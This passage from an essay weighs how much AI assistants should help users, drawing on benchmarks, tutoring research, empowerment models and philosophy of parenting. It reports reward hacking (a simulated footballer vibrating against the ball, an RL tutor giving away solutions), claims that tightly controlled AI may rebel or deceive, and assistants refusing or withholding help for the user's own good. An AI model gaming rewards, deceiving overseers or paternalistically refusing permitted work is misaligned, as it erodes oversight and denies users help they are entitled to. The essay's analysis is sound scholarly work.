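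Some limits are built into the product. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, leads a student through a problem with questions and hints, much as GPT Tutor did in Turkey. Anthropic and Google offer similar modes. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help a person think through a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend, rather than answer it.

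| Rule or feature | Reason for limiting help | Can the user turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution on reliance | Backfire | Largely, by making clear what she wants |
| Claude's constitution on personal decisions | Authority | She makes the decision either way |
| Model Spec on real-world ties | Backfire | No |
| ChatGPT on high-stakes personal decisions | Authority, and some backfire | No switch, though she can press for an opinion |
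| Study mode | Backfire | Yes, at any time |
| Break reminders | Backfire | She can dismiss each one and carry on |

None of these limits is based on the user already having enough help. A break reminder comes closest, but it is meant to prevent harm from overuse and appears whether or not the user already has what she came for.

The makers let users switch off the limits that protect skills, while OpenAI keeps its limit on emotional reliance fixed. This division is defensible because an adult who wants a finished letter knows roughly what she is giving up, whereas somebody who is becoming isolated may not see it happening. But study mode then depends on a student choosing not to get the answer she wants tonight. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, a message told people how much help they were taking. Such a message would suit this student better than a switch because she would not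 have to turn it on.

*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a proposal for testing emotional support, describes when reliance is acceptable. Reliance can preserve a person's autonomy if she freely asked for the guidance or endorsed it, if her own goals shaped it, and if she judged the result before using it. The people who sent Claude's messages unread or unchanged met the first condition and perhaps the second, but not the third.

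### Scoring assistants on human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 25 models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future through deliberate action. One AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and another marked the replies by deducting points for faults. The newest models tested date from the summer of 2025.

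| Behaviour | What the imaginary user writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A question that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice in which she puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision for her | 39.2% |
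| Encourage learning | A request for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, her boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The low score for encouraging learning is the least ambiguous. These users had asked the assistant to hold back, but the typical reply explained everything and then gave the answer. An assistant that followed their instructions would have scored well, so this score can be interpreted without weighing users' wishes against their interests.

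The measure of deferring decisions is more awkward, because the user begs the assistant to decide, often because she is under stress, and the model scores well by declining. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people should not rely on current models for such decisions after a single message. That is reasonable when the model has so little information about her, but it limits her authority over how she decides. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on this measure, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. But Anthropic's models were the worst at avoiding value manipulation (25.1%), meaning that they tended to steer the palindrome lover back towards the money.

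Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. They also had 468 people mark some of the replies, and these people agreed with one another less than the marking model agreed with their average. People may disagree too much about agency for a single number to measure it.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published in October 2026, is a broader successor. Simulated teenagers and adults held 48,540 six-turn conversations, each with one of ten leading models, and a judge model scored the conversations on 809 measures. In tests for desirable behaviour, the models showed it 68.7% of the time, but in tests for harmful behaviour, they avoided it only 53.1% of the time. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the judge model 83.3% of the time.

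### What makers gain from more use

Companies that sell assistants benefit when people come back, and user ratings can push training in the same direction. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered people too much, and later said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. If users tend to reward the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, training on ratings alone would produce more of them.

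Makers also train assistants with preference models, which score replies according to what people are likely to prefer. Sharma and colleagues gave one of Anthropic's preference models 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing the highest-scored reply made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. So this preference model did not favor such replies the way users seem to, but it did not correct for users' preference either.

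The commercial incentive varies. A user who pays a flat monthly fee costs the company more with each message, so the company gains when she keeps subscribing, not when she sends more messages. A company that charges by usage gains from every extra request. Anthropic also published its findings on flattery and trained against it, although a less flattering assistant may be less popular.

Sturgeon and colleagues found one change that fits commercial pressure. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored only 12–24%. The researchers suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse close relationships. Anthropic may instead have decided that flat refusals were cold or condescending to adults, and the scores don't establish which explanation is right.

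### What the records cannot show

A usage record contains only what happened with the assistant, so a researcher cannot tell from it whether someone would have fared better without that help. Suppose the user sends her sister the apology that Claude wrote, and they make up. Without Claude, she might have written a clumsier apology that moved her sister more, or none at all. The man with OCD might have asked his wife, gone to a therapist, or lain awake. Anthropic makes the same point about its study of personal guidance, where 22% of people mentioned other sources of support but the transcripts could not show whom the rest would have asked.

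Records also leave out people who stopped using the assistant, whether because it harmed them or because they no longer needed it. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, so they could not see whether anyone lost ability between the first script and the fiftieth.

Most of this research also comes from the companies, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research* that such analyses often answer the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a spring 2026 pilot, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data. This widens the range of questions, but the data still come only from people who used Claude. Anthropic also proposes to interview people after they have received advice. An interviewer could learn whether the user sent the apology and how her sister took it, but not what the user would have written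 without help.

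## Formal models of when to help less

Usage records cannot show how someone would have fared with less help, and the experiments that took an assistant away followed people for a few terms at most. Researchers can use formal models to study longer periods. They make assumptions about how people learn and what help is worth to them, then calculate how much help is best. The answer is reliable only if the assumptions are, but the calculation shows what someone would need to know before reducing help.

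### Scaffolding

Most of these models build on the metaphor of scaffolding, which Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) introduced in *The role of tutoring in problem solving* to describe how a tutor helped small children build a pyramid of blocks. The adult takes over the parts of a task that are beyond the child, so that the child can concentrate on the parts within reach. For example, a father might steady the base of a tower while his daughter chooses the next block.

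According to the University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)*, a tutor who scaffolds gets the child interested, reduces the number of steps, keeps the child working towards the goal, points out how the result differs from the ideal, controls frustration, and demonstrates how to do the task well. The list does not include withdrawing help, which later researchers made central and called fading. In fading, the tutor hands over more of the work as the learner improves. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) cites research in which learners benefited from seeing worked solutions at first and then producing more and more of the solution themselves.

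Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that the 1976 paper was descriptive. Educators soon merged its scaffolding metaphor with Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a child can do with help but not alone, and he thinks the combination seemed better supported than it was. There was some comparative evidence at the time. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors showed the child the whole construction and asked for a copy, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

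### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven met the same problem while working on Cognitive Tutors, programs that set students exercises and respond to each step. In 2007 they named it the assistance dilemma. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, students with little help have to work things out for themselves but may flounder and waste time. Students with a lot of help get information they would not have found, but may pay less attention and remember less. The tutors withheld the solution at first and added help as a student needed it, through right-or-wrong feedback, hints and the choice of the next exercise.

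Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula across multiple dimensions of instructional assistance*, put the dilemma into an equation:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the chance that the student gets a problem right. Sb and Fb are the benefits of a success and a failure, meaning how much she learns from each, and Sc and Fc are their costs, such as the time they take. L is how much she learns per minute.

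Invented numbers show how the equation produces a peak. Suppose a success takes a student one minute and a failure takes her two, because she has to go over the correction. A failure teaches her 1 unit. A success teaches her 1 unit if she copied a full solution, 4 if she had a hint, and 6 if she had no help.

| Help given | Beginner's chance of success | Beginner's learning per minute | Skilled student's chance of success | Skilled student's learning per minute |
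|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Hint | 70% | 2.4 | 95% | 3.7 |
| None | 20% | 1.1 | 90% | 5.0 |

The beginner learns fastest with a hint, because alone she fails too often. The skilled student learns fastest with no help. So the best amount of help falls as skill grows, and a tutor who never changes it will give the wrong amount for most of the course. GPT Tutor had this fault, since it gave all its students in Turkey hints on the same terms. The result depends on assuming that a success teaches less the more help went into it. If copying a solution taught as much as working it out, full help would be best for both students.

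Experiments support the idea that learning peaks at a middle level of help better than the idea that the peak moves with students' prior knowledge. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (2020) reports that when Bruce McLaren and colleagues compared worked examples, a middle level of help and untutored problems in a chemistry tutor, students learned most with the middle level. But *Exploring the assistance dilemma* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) compared four kinds of teaching material and did not find that students with more prior knowledge needed a different kind from those with less. Worked examples, which give a lot of help, took the least time and effort.

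The method used to evaluate help can also reverse the result. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) evaluated a tutoring program's help with three methods. Two made the help look harmful. The third, which estimated each student's knowledge and the effect of help together, found that help improved both the current answer and later learning. The researchers trust the third method most. Help may have looked harmful under the other two because the students who needed it already knew less.

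### Twenty letters

These equations count only learning, but the user of an AI assistant also wants the work done. Suppose she gets the job, which is mostly writing persuasive letters. She has twenty to write, and her manager marks each out of 10. With full help, every letter scores 9, but she would still score only 4 on her own. With fading help, she does a growing share of the writing herself. The first eight letters score only 6 each, and she writes the other twelve alone and scores 8 on each.

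If the assistant is available throughout, full help gives her 20 × 9 = 180 points, and fading gives her 8 × 6 + 12 × 8 = 144. Fading leaves her 36 points worse off even though she learns to write.

Suppose she loses the assistant partway through, perhaps because her employer bans it. If she loses it after letter 12, full help has earned her 12 × 9 = 108 points, and the remaining eight letters at 4 points each bring the total to 140. Fading still earns her 144, because she had stopped using the assistant after letter 8. Full help earns more only if she keeps the assistant through at least letter 13, which would give her 145. Losing it before letter 8 also interrupts her learning, but fading still earns more as long as her skill has been growing steadily.

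She could also learn first and then go back to full help, which scores a point more per letter than she does alone.

| Assistant disappears after letter | Full help throughout | Fading, then writing alone | Fading, then full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 144 | 144 |
| 12 | 140 | 144 | 148 |
| 16 | 160 | 144 | 152 |
| 20 (it never disappears) | 180 | 144 | 156 |

In the last column, her letters are weaker early on, but she is protected if she loses the assistant. This assumes that her skill survives a year without practice. One reason to doubt that is that the doctors found fewer growths by themselves after months of using AI.

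Whether fading is better than full help depends on how likely she is to lose the assistant. Suppose it will either disappear after letter 8 or last all year. Fading and then writing alone puts her 24 points ahead of full help if the assistant disappears, and 36 points behind if it lasts. Fading is therefore better on average only if the chance of losing the assistant is above 60%. That chance is close to 100% for a student with a supervised exam in June, but it may be quite small for an office worker with a reliable subscription.

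Fading can also be the better choice if she values writing the letters herself. To make up 36 points, each of the twelve letters she writes alone would have to be worth more than 3 extra points to her. So in this example the backfire reason applies only if the help ends or if doing the task has value in itself. The letters never get worse with more help, so a manager who reads only the letters would have no reason to want the assistant to help less.

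An assistant may not learn to fade its help even if its makers want it to teach. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) trained AI mathematics tutors by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for good results and changes its behaviour to get more of it. A weaker AI model played the student. After each conversation, the student tried a similar new problem without seeing anything the tutor had written. The tutor was rewarded for the student's improvement, so it gained nothing by leaving the answer in view. The researchers also penalised the tutor for false statements and for giving the solution away.

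The penalties were necessary. A small tutor trained without them gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them, and the simulated student improved about equally in both cases. The largest tutor learned to ask students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but it stopped setting independent work. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so leaving the student to work alone never produced a benefit before the test.

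That tutor was like someone who judges the year of letters by the first one, where full help scores 9 and fading scores 6. Training an assistant on ratings of single replies or conversations gives it the same short view. The student was a frozen AI model that kept no memory between conversations, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people learn and better evidence about what training rewards.

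### Help that widens a person's choices

Each of these calculations requires knowing what the person is trying to achieve. Assistive robots usually guess the goal from the person's actions and then work towards it, so a robot that guesses wrong will help with the wrong thing. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the robot instead increase the person's control over her surroundings. Such a robot would clear a path to every place she might want to go rather than carry her to one of them.

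To train a robot this way, they needed a measure of control. They used empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had defined in 2005:

empowerment = max I(a ; s′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the person's next few actions, and s′ is the situation that follows. I is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the result by knowing the actions, and "max" means the person chooses among her actions in whatever way makes this largest. If she is in a locked room, she stays there whatever she does, so her empowerment over where she ends up is zero. If she can reliably reach any of four rooms, it is two bits, and each doubling of the rooms adds one more bit. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a similar example, in which a key increases a prisoner's empowerment even if she never chooses to leave.

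The maximum is hard to calculate when there are many possible actions. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) therefore used effective empowerment, which replaces the best possible pattern of actions with the person's usual one. In its simplest form, it is I(aᴴ ; s⁺ | s), where aᴴ is the person's next action and s⁺ is a later situation.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while she types something anyone could predict. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where she has a real choice. From programs already written, they trained it to produce the longest continuation that met this condition:

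−log₂ p < η

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the continuation, given the text so far, and η is a threshold the researchers set. In their simulations η was 0.32, so the assistant learned to continue only while p stayed above about 80%. In a job application letter, the rule would let the assistant add "sincerely" after "Yours" but leave the applicant to explain why they want the job.

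In the simulations, another AI model played the programmer. It solved more than twice as many problems with one of the assistants as with an assistant trained by the best alternative method. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try the empowering assistant and an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit, without telling them which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and afterwards deleted less of what they had accepted.

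The study is small and covers only competitive programming puzzles. The human trial also used a much looser threshold than the simulations (η = 4, or a probability of about 6%) because people in a pilot study preferred it. Participants may simply have liked shorter interruptions. Nobody tested whether they programmed better alone afterwards, so the result supports stopping early as a convenience but does not test the backfire reason.

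Empowerment fails when people need or want to take predictable steps themselves. A predictable step may be what a learner needs to practise. Every digit in a long division follows from the ones before it, so an assistant that writes whatever is predictable would do all of the nine-year-old's homework. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take any action the person would predictably take. But a user who always accepts her sister's invitations would probably still want to answer them herself.

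*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines how giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. If an assistant writes a script that lets a user steer a quarrel with her sister, the sister has less say in how it ends. Some people also want fewer options. A man who asks a chatbot not to reassure him about his driving is deliberately giving up a choice, and an assistant that valued only his range of choices would have a reason to restore it. Ignoring a stated goal has little benefit, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot outperform a helper that knows what the person wants.

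### A robot built on attachment theory

Some designers begin with a theory of good care and train an assistant to follow it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) designed DinoCompanion, a dinosaur-shaped robot for children, to act as a secure base. In their example, a six-year-old is put off by a puzzle with too many pieces. The robot suggests looking for the edge pieces and promises to help if the child gets stuck. The child finds a corner piece and decides to go on alone.

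The researchers recorded 128 pairs of carers and children aged two to ten, and specialists rated possible replies for how good they were (1 to 7) and how risky (0 to 4). They trained the robot to favour replies with a high value of

preference − λ × risk

The weight λ starts at 0.45 and rises when the program's judgement is uncertain. At the starting weight, a reply with a preference score of 6 and a risk of 3 scores 4.65, so it loses to a safe reply that scores 5. If the estimated risk is still above a set limit, the robot refuses to reply. A strict limit let through only 0.3% of high-risk replies but made the robot refuse 18% of the time. The limit the researchers recommend let through 1.2% and led to refusals 9% of the time.

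The robot's model averaged 57.2% on a test of ten skills that used 47,382 short recorded scenes, some modelled on the separations and reunions of the Strange Situation. The best of the 21 other models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 53.4%. Fifteen child development experts averaged 72.3% on a sample of the tasks.

DinoCompanion led on average but scored lower than some rivals on the skills that matter most for a secure base. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on secure-base behaviour (75.3% to 73.0%) and on spotting signs of insecure attachment (86.5% to 69.7%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it on fitting replies to a child's stage of development (70.6% to 58.2%), the skill closest to adapting less as a child grows. Most of DinoCompanion's lead came from adapting to a child's attachment style, staying consistent and remembering earlier conversations. The training recordings and the test scenes both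 came from 128 pairs, and if these were the same families, DinoCompanion also had an advantage over its rivals.

Removing the risk penalty raised the average score to 60.4%, but the robot's ability to detect risk collapsed, so a higher average does not mean a safer robot. The test also scored only replies to recorded scenes, so it cannot show whether children who live with the robot explore more or go to their parents less. According to the design notes, the robot should attract users with "strong stickiness". A secure base is meant to let a child go off and explore, but a child who kept returning to the robot all afternoon would meet the stickiness goal without being any more secure.

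### Wait, fade or ask

Designers could turn this research into simple rules for an assistant. It could wait for a signal before helping, reduce its help as the user's skill grows, or ask which tasks the user wants to keep doing.

Waiting for a signal is the easiest rule to follow, and it fits Winnicott's objection to anticipatory help. It fails when people don't know they need help. A tenant about to sign a lease cannot ask about a clause she hasn't noticed. Students using tutoring software often keep guessing after several mistakes instead of asking for a hint. *Extending the Hint Factory* describes a program that uses earlier students' work to predict when a student needs a hint she hasn't requested. Such predictions matter because withholding too much help leads to frustration and wasted time, according to *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance*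 (2022). Waiting also does nothing for the man with OCD, because he gives a clear signal thirty times a night.

Fading suits learners, but it requires the assistant to know how skilled the user is. Wood's tutor could watch a child place each block. An assistant learns less about how well a user writes the more of her letters it writes, and nothing if it writes them all. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* makes a related point, that an AI's help can become part of the work under assessment, so good work need not mean a capable author. Even if the assistant knew her skill exactly, it could withdraw help when she never wanted to learn. She would get mediocre letters in exchange for a skill she has no use for, which would be paternalistic unless she had agreed to it.

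Asking the user avoids that problem, because she knows better than the assistant whether she will lose access to it and how much she cares about writing the letters herself. Asking fails when she answers carelessly or cannot yet know the answer. Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people and can make an assistant a burden, and a busy person will say "just do it" to stop the questions. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages might also have said "just do it" beforehand. Her answer can also go out of date, for instance if she changes jobs.

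| Rule | What the assistant has to know | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a signal | When she is asking | She needs help but doesn't realise it, or asks compulsively |
| Fade with skill | What she can do alone | It withdraws help from someone who only wanted the task done |
| Ask which tasks to keep | When a question is worth the interruption | She answers in a hurry and regrets it later |

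A designer could combine the rules so that each makes up for weaknesses in another. The assistant would ask once when a kind of task starts to recur, fade its help only on the tasks she wants to learn, and wait for her request on everything else, except to warn her of serious harm she is unlikely to see coming. It could ask again after a few months. In the example of the twenty letters, it could ask before the first letter whether she expects to lose the assistant after the eighth or keep it all year. Fading gains her 24 points in the first case and loses her 36 in the second.

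## Whether a model of parenting can guide an AI that serves adults

The rules about waiting, fading and asking come from people who cared for or taught others, usually children. Some researchers go further and propose care itself, or even motherhood, as a model for how AI should treat people. But many users of an assistant are adults, who can argue with it, ignore it or cancel their subscription.

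### Carers as a model for AI

Brian Christian, who writes books about computing, thinks that the training of AI has been moving towards something like care. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) begins with programs that learn to earn a numerical reward. These programs find loopholes. Two graduate students rewarded a simulated footballer for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate against the ball, taking possession many times a second. Parents have the same trouble with rewards. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found that she was force-feeding him water.

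Later programs watched what a person did, inferred their goal and adopted it. Christian finds this closer to care and connects it with work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues on how infants experience care. Powerful people usually make others serve their goals, but a carer takes on the goals of someone less capable. More recently, developers have trained assistants on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, which Christian compares to asking a focus group.

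Christian doesn't think that adopting someone's goals is enough, because a program that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would help him gamble. He thinks care also has to help people look after one another and, where possible, stop needing care. He illustrates this with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone in small rooms and a machine meets their needs. When a woman feels unwell, medical equipment drops from the ceiling to treat her, but she has little idea how to comfort her own son. The story is not evidence, but it describes a loss that the experiments with fractions and programming did not measure. A person can keep all her work skills and still get out of the habit of looking after anyone.

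In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), Gopnik argues that parents should be less like carpenters, who work to a plan, and more like gardeners, who prepare good conditions and accept that the plants will grow in their own way. Gardening is hard work, so her advice is more about how much parents control than how much they help. An assistant that followed it could check every fact in a user's cover letter without deciding what sort of job the user should want.

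At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal for modeling AI on parents. He expects AI to become more intelligent than people, and said the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it still cares about people when it could overpower them.

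Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who led the creation of the image collection ImageNet, argued at the same conference that motherhood was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that protects people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, which is to build AI that can only pursue goals people give it, within fixed limits. He suggested empathy and submission to humans as two of those limits and compared them to instincts.

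Hinton worried that a powerful AI might harm people, but a maternal instinct would not determine how much it should help them, since mothers who hover usually love their children too. His comparison also fits only the start of childhood, before Winnicott's mother begins to adapt less closely. Li's reply is more relevant to how much an AI should help, because respecting people's agency is close to the authority reason. Under LeCun's proposal, an assistant would have no motherly view of what is good for a user beyond the goals and limits people had set.

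Psychoanalysts have been more interested in what users look for in a chatbot. In *The Machine That Does Not Dream*, an essay for the American Psychoanalytic Association, Buchman argues that people are demanding because they misunderstand us, need things from us and have to make up with us afterwards, while a chatbot soothes us without asking for anything in return. She fears that its immediate answers may close off what Winnicott called transitional space, the area between a person and the world where play and imagination happen. She thinks comfort becomes dangerous when it replaces other people.

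Buchman offers this as a reflection and has no data on users. Winnicott's own examples also complicate it, since he thought a blanket helped a baby, and a blanket has no inner life either. But a blanket's meaning comes entirely from the baby, whereas a chatbot produces words of its own. If Buchman is right, an assistant that deliberately misunderstood its user now and then would gain nothing, because the user would have nobody to make up with.

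### Raising the AI

Some writers make the reverse proposal, that people should act as parents to AI. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) start from Alan Turing's 1950 comparison between training a machine and educating a child. They propose "autonomy-supporting parenting", which begins with strong guidance and gradually transfers decisions to the AI. The parents rely more on dialogue than control and hope the AI will adopt good values as its own. In practice, developers would consider the AI's preferences in training and negotiate its rules with it.

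Some writers argue that permanent control of a very capable AI would probably provoke it to rebel. They admit that loosening control carries considerable risks, but think these are smaller. They also predict that AI systems brought up in this way would deceive less and exploit fewer loopholes in their rewards, which developers could test.

A parent can loosen control partly because a young child's mistakes are usually small and because people have long experience of how children turn out. Developers have neither advantage with a very capable AI. Mossakowski and Grass's proposal also concerns how much freedom the AI should have, which is a separate question from how much it should help, since even an assistant under the tightest control could write all of a user's letter or none of it. Research on overparenting therefore bears on their proposal only by analogy.

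### When an adult asks

Parents may overrule a small child, and much of the research on holding back help assumes this. Gheaus (2021) argues in *The best available parent* that a right to control another person's life requires that person's consent. If she cannot consent, the control must be justified by her interests or those of third parties, never by the interests of the person in control. Children cannot give this consent, so parents decide for them. A user who asks for a complete letter can decide for herself, so this reasoning does not permit an assistant to give her only half of one.

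An assistant that refuses to help purely for the user's good is being paternalistic in the ordinary sense. One defense is that refusing is not controlling, because the user can still write the letter herself or open a different program. A friend who won't write your love letters, for example, has not taken charge of your life. But the friend probably has reasons of her own, such as embarrassment, and if every popular assistant refused for the user's good, the user could not easily go elsewhere.

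Christian lists four grounds on which a carer might refuse a request. The carer may have its own preferences, which for an AI include society's preference that it not help build bombs. The person may later be grateful for the refusal, as an adult is glad that her parents kept her from putting metal into an electric socket. Some of her goals may be higher than others. Or there may be facts about what is good for her, regardless of what she wants.

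Society's objection to bombs applies whatever the user's age. For the other three, the carer has to know something about the person that the person herself is overlooking. A parent knows about electricity and has watched the child for years, while an assistant may have ten lines of text from a stranger. Christian cites Netflix, whose developers know what people click and how long they watch, but have much less idea whether a late-night binge did them any good.

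An assistant that comments on a user's own decisions is an outsider, like the doctors and courts that Saunders discusses. The user is entitled to at least as much freedom in choosing her own dinner as parents have in choosing their child's. The assistant can tell her something she may have missed, for instance that a dish contains nuts when she has mentioned an allergy, but it should not withhold the recipe because a healthier one exists.

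A defender of the parenting model can reply that adults also ask others to limit the help they give. A student turns on study mode, or the man who worries about his driving asks a chatbot to stop reassuring him. Because the user has given permission, the assistant can do as SPACE parents do without having a parent's authority. This reply is weaker when the user later changes their mind, because it is not obvious which instruction should count. An assistant could ask at the start what to do in that case.

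Care between adults is also a better model for an assistant than care for a child. The supportive partners in Feeney's studies were available and did not interfere, and an assistant can do the same without deciding what its user should learn.

### Childhood ends

Parents expect their children to need them less over time. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, the philosophers who wrote *Family Values* (2014), hold that parents must raise a child with enough autonomy to become the author of her own life, according to *What Justifies the Family* in The Philosophers' Magazine. That aim gives parents a rough schedule. A person might start using an AI assistant at twenty and still use it at eighty, with no age at which she is supposed to have outgrown it. If the assistant steadily reduced its help, it would eventually become useless to her, but if it never did, she might depend on it for life.

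Parenthood does not end completely, however. In a reply to critics, Brighouse and Swift discuss the value of continuing relationships between parents and their adult children. A mother may still tell her thirty-five-year-old son how long to roast a chicken when he rings. Winnicott thought independence is never absolute, and that a healthy adult and the people around him depend on one another. So continuing to rely on an assistant is not in itself a failure.

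Some good care does not aim at independence. Christian mentions hospices, which can prepare people for an experience of their own but not to manage alone. Similarly, opticians don't weaken lenses each year to teach wearers to see without them, because they would not learn.

An adult may also want less help over time with some tasks but not others. A woman learning Spanish, for example, may want the assistant to correct less of her Spanish as she improves, but to keep doing her tax return every year. She is a beginner at both, so the assistant can't tell from her skill which kind of help to reduce. Parents can assume that a child needs to learn to dress and read, but someone has to ask an adult what she wants to learn.

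An assistant may also be harder to outgrow than other comforts. Winnicott observed that a child's blanket gradually loses its meaning as the child's interests spread, and that the child does not usually mourn it. But a company that keeps improving an assistant gives people new reasons to come back, and can message people who stop using it.

### Parents have lives of their own

Unlike the mother Winnicott describes, an AI assistant has no office or novel to go back to. Philosophers of parenthood disagree about how much a parent's own life should count, so their arguments can show what happens to good-enough care when the carer has no life of their own to protect.

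*The Best Available Parent* (Blog of the APA, 2026) points out that states automatically give parents a great deal of legal control over a vulnerable person, without checking anything. Gheaus argues that the moral right to raise a child belongs to whoever, among the people willing to do it, would serve the child's interests best, rather than to the birth parents as such or to everyone who would be adequate. She expects this to change less in practice than it seems to, because a newborn already has a relationship with the woman who carried it and children need continuity.

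Gheaus imagines a disaster in which some volunteers would save as many lives as the best rescuers, but more slowly, leaving people in pain for longer. Taking part might be the most valuable thing the volunteers ever do, but she thinks this gives them no claim to carry out the rescue. She thinks a merely adequate parent who insists on raising a child is in the same position. In judging whether one carer is better than another, she counts helping a child come to terms with the death of the family cat, because it protects the child from a harm. Singing slightly nicer lullabies gives the child only a trivial benefit, and perhaps should not count at all.

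Brighouse and Swift take the opposite side. As Gheaus reports their view, the relationship between parent and child is unique, and many adults need to raise a child to flourish fully. The child did not choose to depend on the parent, who is responsible for her and shapes her mind, and she loves the parent without reflection. They conclude that, within limits, an adult's interest in being a parent can outweigh a child's interest in having the best possible parent.

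Liam Shields's standard in *How bad can a good enough parent be?* also gives weight to both sides, weighing any shortfall in an upbringing against the parents' interest. Shields (2022) replies to Gheaus in *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Parents?* Even if only the child's interests can justify a parent's control, he argues, it doesn't follow that the parent must serve them as well as possible, because serving them well enough would also satisfy the principle. He describes a mother who leaves a dreadful job for her dream job, in an area that is a little worse for children. If her interests counted for nothing, she could lose custody for moving. In a reply summarised on PhilArchive, Scott Altman (2022) denies that love and respect require parents to consider only the child's welfare.

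None of these philosophers was writing about software, but each view has implications for it. Gheaus's view is about who should do the caring, so the first question would be whether the assistant is the best helper available. A friend who knows both sisters may be better placed to help with the quarrel, and the assistant could say so. Her principle about control would also apply to any limit that a user cannot switch off, such as OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance. The limit would have to serve the user or other people, and the company's own benefit could not justify it. Gheaus also denies that parents have a right to shut out other adults whose company is good for the child, which would count against an assistant that replaced a user's friends.

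Only one of the four features that Brighouse and Swift find in parenthood clearly applies to an AI assistant. An assistant that advises a user every day may well shape what she believes and wants. But she was not born into its care, it is not responsible for her whole life, and few people would want her to love it. Brighouse and Swift would presumably want the assistant to protect her ability to make up her own mind, without giving it the latitude they give parents, because it does not need the relationship to flourish.

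Under Shields's standard, how far a carer may fall short depends on the carer's own interest, so a carer with no such interest may not fall short at all. He notices something similar in Gheaus's imagined case where storks deliver babies and no adult has a relationship with a child beforehand. In that case, he says, a view like his can be based only on the child's interests and may resemble Gheaus's. An argument for accepting good-enough parenting therefore gives very little support for accepting a good-enough AI assistant.

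An assistant's makers and the other users who need the same computers also have interests, but these could excuse stopping early only in the rare case where a tiny improvement would use a great deal of computing power. Mossakowski and Grass would add that an AI might one day have interests of its own, and that something like the tired parent's excuse would then apply to it too.

Brighouse and Swift also argue that parents who look after themselves show their child how to balance her own needs against other people's. Adults have mostly learned this already, but someone who spends hours with a helper that never needs anything may get out of practice, which is close to Buchman's worry. It would not help much for an assistant to pretend to be tired, because it would be lying to the user, who would learn only how to be considerate to a program.

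### What a seller might call good enough

A company's free assistant might write three paragraphs of a job letter and offer the fourth only to subscribers. Another company might shorten all its assistant's replies because long ones use more computing. Either company could say it was leaving users room to grow. A mother who says the same to her daughter may also be making an excuse, but she is affected by how her daughter turns out.

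Holding back may be good for the user even when the company benefits from it. Parents in the Melbourne sleep trial wanted to sleep, and the researchers found no lasting harm to their babies. A company can also have a financial reason to give unlimited help that isn't good for the user, because if it encourages people to do more for themselves, they may switch to a competitor that doesn't.

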